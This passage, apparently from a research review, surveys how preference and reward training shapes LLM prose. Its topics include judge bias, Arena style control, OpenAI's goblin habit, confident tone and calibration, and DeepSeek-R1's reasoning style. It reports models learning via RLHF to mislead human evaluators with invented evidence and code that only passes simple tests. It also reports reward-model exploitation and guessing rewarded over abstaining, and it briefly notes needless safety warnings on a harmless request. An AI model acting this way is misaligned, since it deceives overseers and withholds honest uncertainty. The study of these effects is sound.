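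Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, looked at a preference for model-written stories in general. They collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one open model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as novelty, fluency and surprise, with the authorship hidden.

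The human raters scored the model stories slightly higher than the human stories on 10 of the 11 qualities, but only the differences for authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge scored the model stories significantly higher on all 11. Across the 11 qualities, the judge scored the model stories an average of 0.40 points higher, compared with 0.14 for the human raters. It gave every model story full marks on six qualities, including originality and creativity. It also gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so nearly every story got top marks, and the difference between model and human stories was no larger than in the human ratings.

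The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories. Tutone and colleagues used a measure of agreement that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's scores fell as a story's perplexity rose, which fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, but the human ratings also fell slightly.

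This finding comes from one judge and 200 stories, and the human and model stories answered different prompts. *StoryAlign* (2026) found a similar problem in reward models, which were much less accurate when the better story in a pair was written by a human and the other by a model. An older study, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), suggests that some people may share part of this bias. Its model judges and non-expert human judges both tended to rate model stories as more creative than human ones, but its expert judges did not. A model judge trained on ratings from non-experts may have learned the preference from them.

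### The same models as writers and judges

The training that makes a model's prose more predictable might also lead it to rate predictable prose more highly when it acts as a judge. Its ratings would then reward later models for writing even more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by comparing the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They also included the final OLMo-2 model, which had additionally been trained on checkable rewards. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

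They measured predictability with a second model, the reader, which calculates the average surprise of a story $y$ with tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, given its prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\mathrm{reader}}(w_t \mid x, w_1 \cdots w_{t-1})$$

Leaving out the prompt made short texts look unpredictable just because they were short, since the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict when the subject is unknown. One story that was only the word "Silence" scored 6.2 without its prompt, while the base models' stories average about 2 with theirs.

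| Model | Surprise for the other family's base model | Surprise for its own family's final model, minus that for its own base model | Effect of surprise on its choices as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 | +0.024 |
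| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 | +0.076 |

SFT accounted for the whole drop in surprise for an outside reader, but the DPO stories were even more familiar than the SFT stories to each family's final model. DPO therefore seems to have moved the prose towards a style familiar to tuned models but not to base models. The two families share much of this style, since largely the same stories were familiar to both final models. The figures for the base and final models somewhat exaggerate the change, because those models were also the readers, and a model predicts its own writing easily.

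To see whether the judges' preferences changed too, the researchers showed each judge 200 pairs of stories from the other family and fitted the equation

$$p_x = a + b\,\big(s(x) - s(y)\big) + c\,\big(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y\big)$$

Now $x$ and $y$ are the two stories, $p_x$ is the judge's preference for $x$, and $\ell$ is a story's length. The last column of the table gives $b$, the effect of surprise when the lengths are equal. If $b$ is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable story. The values in the table come from asking which story is better, because the tuned judges failed the scrambling test for "more creative".

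OLMo-2 leaned slightly towards predictable stories before any tuning, and tuning hardly changed that. Zephyr's DPO model moved towards less predictable ones. The estimated preference for the more predictable story did not grow by as much as one percentage point in either family. The true increase could be larger, since the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent interval is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with an unusually large difference in surprise.

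This is evidence against a strong effect in these two families, but a test with two small models and ten prompts can't show whether the much larger judges that developers use have one. Each pair also combined stories from different stages of training, so a judge that preferred later models' stories for some other reason would appear to prefer predictability. Because no judge evaluated its own family's stories, the experiment doesn't contradict the findings on self-preference.

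The researchers tried to make cleaner pairs by having one Zephyr model write both stories in each pair. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. One described a river that is visible on a map but hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers themselves preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs from this attempt. A judge's apparent bias towards predictable text may therefore partly be a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

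Tuning did change how the judges responded to length. When asked for the more creative story, the Zephyr and OLMo-2 judges both favoured longer stories more after tuning than before. When asked for the better story, the Zephyr judges did too, but the OLMo-2 judges moved further towards shorter stories.

### Style control on the Arena

Developers also want to do well on public leaderboards, which rank models by people's votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the voter didn't know which models were answering. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each chat model.

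In August 2024 the research group that started the leaderboard tried to separate a model's strength from its style. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style features to the formula for the probability that model $A$ beats model $B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(m_A - m_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

The numbers $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the models' strengths. Each $f_k$ counts one style feature in an answer (tokens, headers, lists or pieces of bold text). Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 520 tokens against 500 counts for much less than 40 against 20. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights $\gamma_k$ together from all the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes those wins to length and gives the model a lower strength.

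Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If these weights are per standard deviation, which is the usual practice, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56 per cent of otherwise even contests, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51 per cent. Without length in the formula, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists.

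| Model | Rank from votes alone | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had tied for sixth place, and style control spread them over 14 places. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank and rose only one place on the harder prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

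The correction may go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by explaining more, and the regression also counts that advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually rejected padding, so some of the effect the regression assigns to length probably comes from content.

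*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the answer's tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users ask a model to insult them. Emoji made practically no difference after controlling for tone and the other features.

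### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick the same month showed how much a model tuned for votes could gain. The technology site Tech Edition reported that Maverick had climbed to second place on the leaderboard, but the version ranked there was an "experimental chat version", which Meta's website described as "optimised for conversationality". Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

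LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. The model dropped in rank when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

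LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts the released model 15th of 101 at its launch on an index that combines tests of ability. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but tuning for conversation seems to have mattered a good deal. Meta hasn't published how the two versions differ, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from style. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its customised version as experimental.

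Developers could also test many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in a passage that Willison quotes, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best score is like best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and it selects for whatever voters like, including style. LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the advantage is small, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6 per cent of contests. However, this estimate concerns lucky scores, and a variant whose style really does attract more votes will keep its advantage.

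Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer who wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still test several private variants, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them to help improve their models.

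Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The controlled version seems to be the default for ordinary chat, since an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* makes an exception for search. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

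In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It now corrects for both biases. The second might arise because people prefer the style they have just been reading, or because they had chosen a company whose models they already liked.

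### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also spread a habit that no voter or developer wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody thought this especially alarming.

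The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that called for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

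The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Using Codex, its coding tool, the company compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. If the words had no effect on the scores, the figure should be about 50 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, how much higher the scores were, or whether a model judge produced the reward.

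Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread beyond it. As the creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over from one setting to the other, and that reused answers can then reinforce it in a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
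2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

The last two steps weaken the KL penalty, because after SFT on such examples the model already starts with the habit, as it does in the later rounds of iterative DPO. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 1,000 and each generation's training triples its odds. If every generation starts where the last one stopped, the word appears in about 2.6 per cent of answers after three generations, although each penalty measured no more than a threefold change in the odds.

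OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the loop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reused answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without those examples, which it would have needed to do to separate the two effects.

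OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex that the model must never talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

Tutone and colleagues warn of a larger loop of the same kind, in which models prepare the training data, judge the results and train their successors without human supervision. The word "goblin" was fairly easy to trace because it is rare and readers found it odd. If a judge model slightly favoured an even tone or a tidy closing sentence, the same process could strengthen that habit, but the change would be much harder to notice because both are already common in the prose.

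## Why the tone is confident whether or not the answer is right

A reader deciding how far to trust an answer often has only its wording to go by, and the wording can mislead even when the model's probabilities are accurate. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence in each. It gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its results. But it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so a reader can't tell the 35 right answers from the 15 wrong ones by their wording.

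The model's *internal probability* is the chance it assigns to an answer being right, which is 70 per cent in the example. *Accuracy* is how often its answers are right, also 70 per cent. *Assertiveness* is how certain its words sound, and here they sound completely certain. Calibration is agreement between accuracy and either internal probability or assertiveness, so a model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its wording is badly calibrated.

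The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. DeVilling's model has an error of 0 when confidence is measured from its internal probabilities. The error is 0.3 when confidence is measured from its wording, if an unhedged statement counts as 100 per cent confidence.

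A low error doesn't make the wording useful. A model that said "I'm 70 per cent sure" with all 50 answers, 35 of them right, would also have an error of 0, but the reader couldn't tell which 15 to doubt. Suppose it instead said it was 90 per cent sure of 30 answers, of which 27 were right, and 40 per cent sure of the other 20, of which eight were right. The error would still be 0, but the reader would know to check the 20 less certain answers.

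For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the model's internal probability for each answer from the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that the largest models it tested were well calibrated on such questions. Free text is harder because a model can word the same claim in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". Users of a chat model normally don't see these probabilities.

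Reinforcement learning can also distort a model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Sharpening is one possible reason. Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it draws answers in those proportions, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ per cent of the time. If training makes it always give the likelier answer, its accuracy rises to 60 per cent, but its calibration worsens because it now gives that answer a probability of 100 per cent.

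### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. They prove that, for arbitrary facts like this, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number is a good estimate of how many facts the data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The result holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

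This doesn't make false statements inevitable in a chat model, which could learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to learn this because of how tests award points. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing has an expected score of

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

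and abstaining has an expected score of 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that picks dates at random for 1,000 strangers' birthdays will score about 2.7 points and make about 997 false claims. A model that admits it doesn't know will score nothing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. Guessing then pays only if

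$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented details.

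Benchmarks influence a model only indirectly, through developers who choose training methods that raise the scores. Checkable rewards influence it directly, because the same calculation applies to the reward. In both cases, the calculation helps explain why a model gives an answer, but it explains the confident tone less well. A program that looks only for the right date gives the same point to "30 September" and to "possibly 30 September, but I'm not sure". If the scoring ignores doubt, something else must discourage the model from expressing it.

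### Raters find fewer errors in assertive answers

The people who rate answers may be one reason for the confident tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with instructions that varied the tone. In one, they told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and in another to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Crowd workers who couldn't see these instructions marked each answer for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

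| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence per pair of answers. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

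The sample is small, so the real error rates of the two styles may be closer than they look. The researchers checked 300 answers across five versions of the instructions, and their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The instructions also changed the content, since cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither problem easily explains why crowd workers found *fewer* errors in the assertive answers.

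Other crowd workers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. In a separate regression, factual errors lowered the quality rating much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score confident answers higher. However, the correlation alone can't establish whether confidence raised the ratings or good answers sounded more confident.

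Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They mainly compared it with Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without RLHF. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in size, data and developer, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

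### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison by testing models before and after preference training. They asked each model to answer common-sense questions and state its confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a range of scores before the training and mostly high ones after it.

To test whether reward models encourage this, the researchers took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to the end of each answer. The reward models consistently preferred an answer marked 7 to 10 over an identical copy marked 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose the bad answer in a pair much more often than before when it had the high score and the good answer had the low one.

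The copies differed only in the confidence line, so the preference must come from that line. But a number at the end of an answer is an unusual way to express doubt, and a reward model might react differently to "probably" in the middle of a sentence.

In Leng and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six sets of questions with and without written reasoning. These results don't support their statement that PPO made calibration worse. For Mistral 7B without written reasoning, the error rose on five of the six sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

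The results on school arithmetic show how a model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time. With written reasoning, the SFT version of Llama 3 8B was right 54.8 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 43.7 points. After PPO it was right 73.9 per cent of the time, with an error of 25.7 points. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 98.5 per cent before PPO and 99.6 per cent after. Confidence barely changed, and the error fell because more of the answers were right.

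Training can also correct the confidence itself. In one of their methods, Leng and colleagues remove the confidence line, let the reward model score the answer alone, and then adjust the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer alone, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below average, a confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.8, while a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.8. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reward model scores the answer above the recent average.

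On common-sense questions without written reasoning, this cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error to 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent. But the stated confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence overall, more like the speaker who is always 70 per cent sure than one who knows which answers to doubt.

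### Convincing wrong answers

If training rewards whatever persuades a rater, it could make wrong answers harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems it was given.

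The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available for its problem. This imitated their evaluators in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

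People then judged answers to 250 questions of each kind from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
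|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points higher |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers. In the first row, they ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't explain its figures.

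A more confident tone explains at most part of why evaluators were misled. After training, the question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers and made consistent but false arguments. The programs became less readable, but evaluators still accepted more of the faulty ones because they contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

The time limits matter too, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read properly in three minutes. Evaluators with more time would probably catch more mistakes, but the raters who produce much of the preference data may be just as rushed.

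Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, isolated the effect of one surface feature, length. They took a model's answer to a question and had the model write several explanations for it, some longer than others. The answer was already fixed, so a longer explanation couldn't make it more accurate. 301 participants in the United States read the explanations and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident.

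Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy in general. The size of this error is hard to interpret, because the researchers chose to include many questions on which the models had low internal confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 55 per cent of the selected questions correctly, PaLM 2, a Google model, 50 per cent, and a version of GPT-4o 63 per cent. People who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have overestimated them however the answers were worded. The effect of length doesn't depend on this choice of questions.

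### From weighing a dilemma to giving a verdict

A model's style can also become more assertive without new human ratings. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) aimed to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that the two duties in each, as encoded, couldn't both be met. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 then wrote arguments about each dilemma from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism.

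The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared every pair for the quality of the argument, judging each pair in both orders. Training reinforced the answers that won. The model was a reasonably good judge at the start. On a separate set of human-written arguments, it gave a consistent preference for two-thirds of the pairs and agreed with people on 78.5 per cent of those.

The model saw each dilemma twice during training, and its style changed in between. Words such as "must" and "should" became more common by one standard deviation, or by about a quarter of that after allowing for longer answers. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. On the execution of a prisoner, for example, the model explained early in training why a person has dignity, but later declared that "we" must set sentiment aside. The reward favoured words of obligation more than any other feature the researchers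 measured. The model also used "may" and "might" more often, so the new style wasn't uniformly dogmatic.

The researchers next compared the trained model with the original on tests not used in training. When the model scored its own replies to people seeking everyday advice, the share that were indirect fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. When a larger Gemma model that had no part in the training did the scoring, the drop was smaller, at 10.6 percentage points. On ambiguous moral questions, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent.

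The model became more decisive, but its judgment didn't improve. Its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5 per cent of advice posts, up from 5.2 per cent.

The original model could already write directly. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt and no further training, only 0.1 per cent of its replies were indirect. This fits the earlier argument that training can easily reinforce a style the model already has. The study tested one small model, ran each version of the method once, and had no people rate the answers. The model's tendency to favour certain arguments may also come partly from human preferences in its earlier training.

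### How far the "polite liar" argument holds

DeVilling attributes confident falsehoods to the way RLHF rewards models. Raters reward answers that are helpful, complete and polished, and mark down answers that admit ignorance, so the reward depends on the impression an answer makes and not on whether it is true. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for the truth. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On this view, the model is indifferent to truth but has no intention to deceive.

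The argument is conceptual, and its examples are anecdotes. In one, an unnamed commercial model gives the exact time in Tokyo, then says when challenged that it has no clock. But the experiments support two of the argument's premises. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave cautious answers the lowest quality ratings, though instructing the model to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, which could explain part of the low ratings. In Leng and colleagues' study, reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, even when the answers were bad.

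Preference training does reward truth, apparently to the extent that the rater or reward model can detect it. Factual errors slightly lowered the crowd workers' ratings. Ordinary PPO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school arithmetic by 19 points, even though the reward model had no list of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which RLHF made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose and accuracy didn't, but on tasks that evaluators found hard to judge in the time they had.

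RLHF also can't be the only cause. A base model produces false birthdays before any rater has seen its answers, scoring that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guesses, and the Gemma model became more categorical by judging its own answers. How much each cause matters in today's commercial models is uncertain, because most of the confidence measurements here come from models released between 2022 and 2024, and developers have changed their training since then.

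Models that hedge are the hardest case for this argument. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it warned that this might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, and advised against trying without proper knowledge. Command 52B gave a recipe. The model with RLHF sounded more assertive on average, yet it added warnings to a harmless request. The study of "rather than" found that an instruction to be honest also makes models disclaim stronger claims more often.

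Caution of this kind can be as uninformative as constant certainty. Llama 2's warnings seem to be more about safety than about whether the recipe is correct, and a reader who sees similar warnings on every answer can't use them to tell which answers are wrong. DeVilling's proposed remedy is to compare how confident an answer sounds with how much evidence supports it, and to count both overstatement and needless hedging as failures. But DeVilling acknowledges that measuring the evidence is an unsolved problem.

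Steyvers and colleagues tried a simpler version, using the model's internal probability in place of evidence. They had models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the internal probability, participants' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The default explanations had left out this useful information about the model's confidence.

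## What happens to the prose when training rewards only correct answers

If much of a chat model's polish comes from training it to write answers that people and other models rate highly, its prose should get worse when neither judges the writing. We can test this with checkable rewards, where a program verifies only the result.

The exact solution to the training objective predicts less damage than one might expect. Two correct solutions $A$ and $B$ to the same problem $x$ earn the same reward, so at the optimum

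$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

Correct proofs, whether clear or clumsy, therefore stay in the same proportion as in the starting model. The clumsy style should spread only if it leads to right answers more often, if another part of the reward favours it (such as a penalty for every token), or if the KL penalty is too weak to preserve the proportion, and all three seem to happen.

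### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a 671-billion-parameter base model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model earned equally weighted rewards for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The researchers avoided reward models on these tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit them during long training.

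R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its solutions grew much longer and were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. The base model's training data were mostly in those two languages, which may explain the mixture. The KL penalty did little to prevent it. Its weight $\beta$ was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so small changes in the language could add up over 10,400 steps.

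Some of the new style was probably useful. The word "wait", which R1-Zero wrote when it rechecked a step, was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000. Words such as "however", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. If rechecking produces more right answers, rewarding correctness will also make the words that accompany rechecking more common, whether or not readers like them.

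### Making the reasoning readable

Guo and colleagues used human judgment again when they trained the second model, R1. They collected R1-Zero's solutions and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples before any reinforcement learning.

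The rewriting also changed the voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues call the motive for these examples primarily "product-driven", since users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, but they concede that it may lead users to trust the model too much. The voice has probably spread to Olmo 3 Think, which was trained to imitate the reasoning of R1 and one other model.

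To keep the reasoning in one language, they added another reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The table shows the model's results at successive stages of training. The first three rows are tests with known answers: AIME, CNMO (a Chinese mathematics olympiad) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). In the last row, a model judge compares answers to general requests.

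| | R1-Zero | After the rewritten examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | After a larger round of SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
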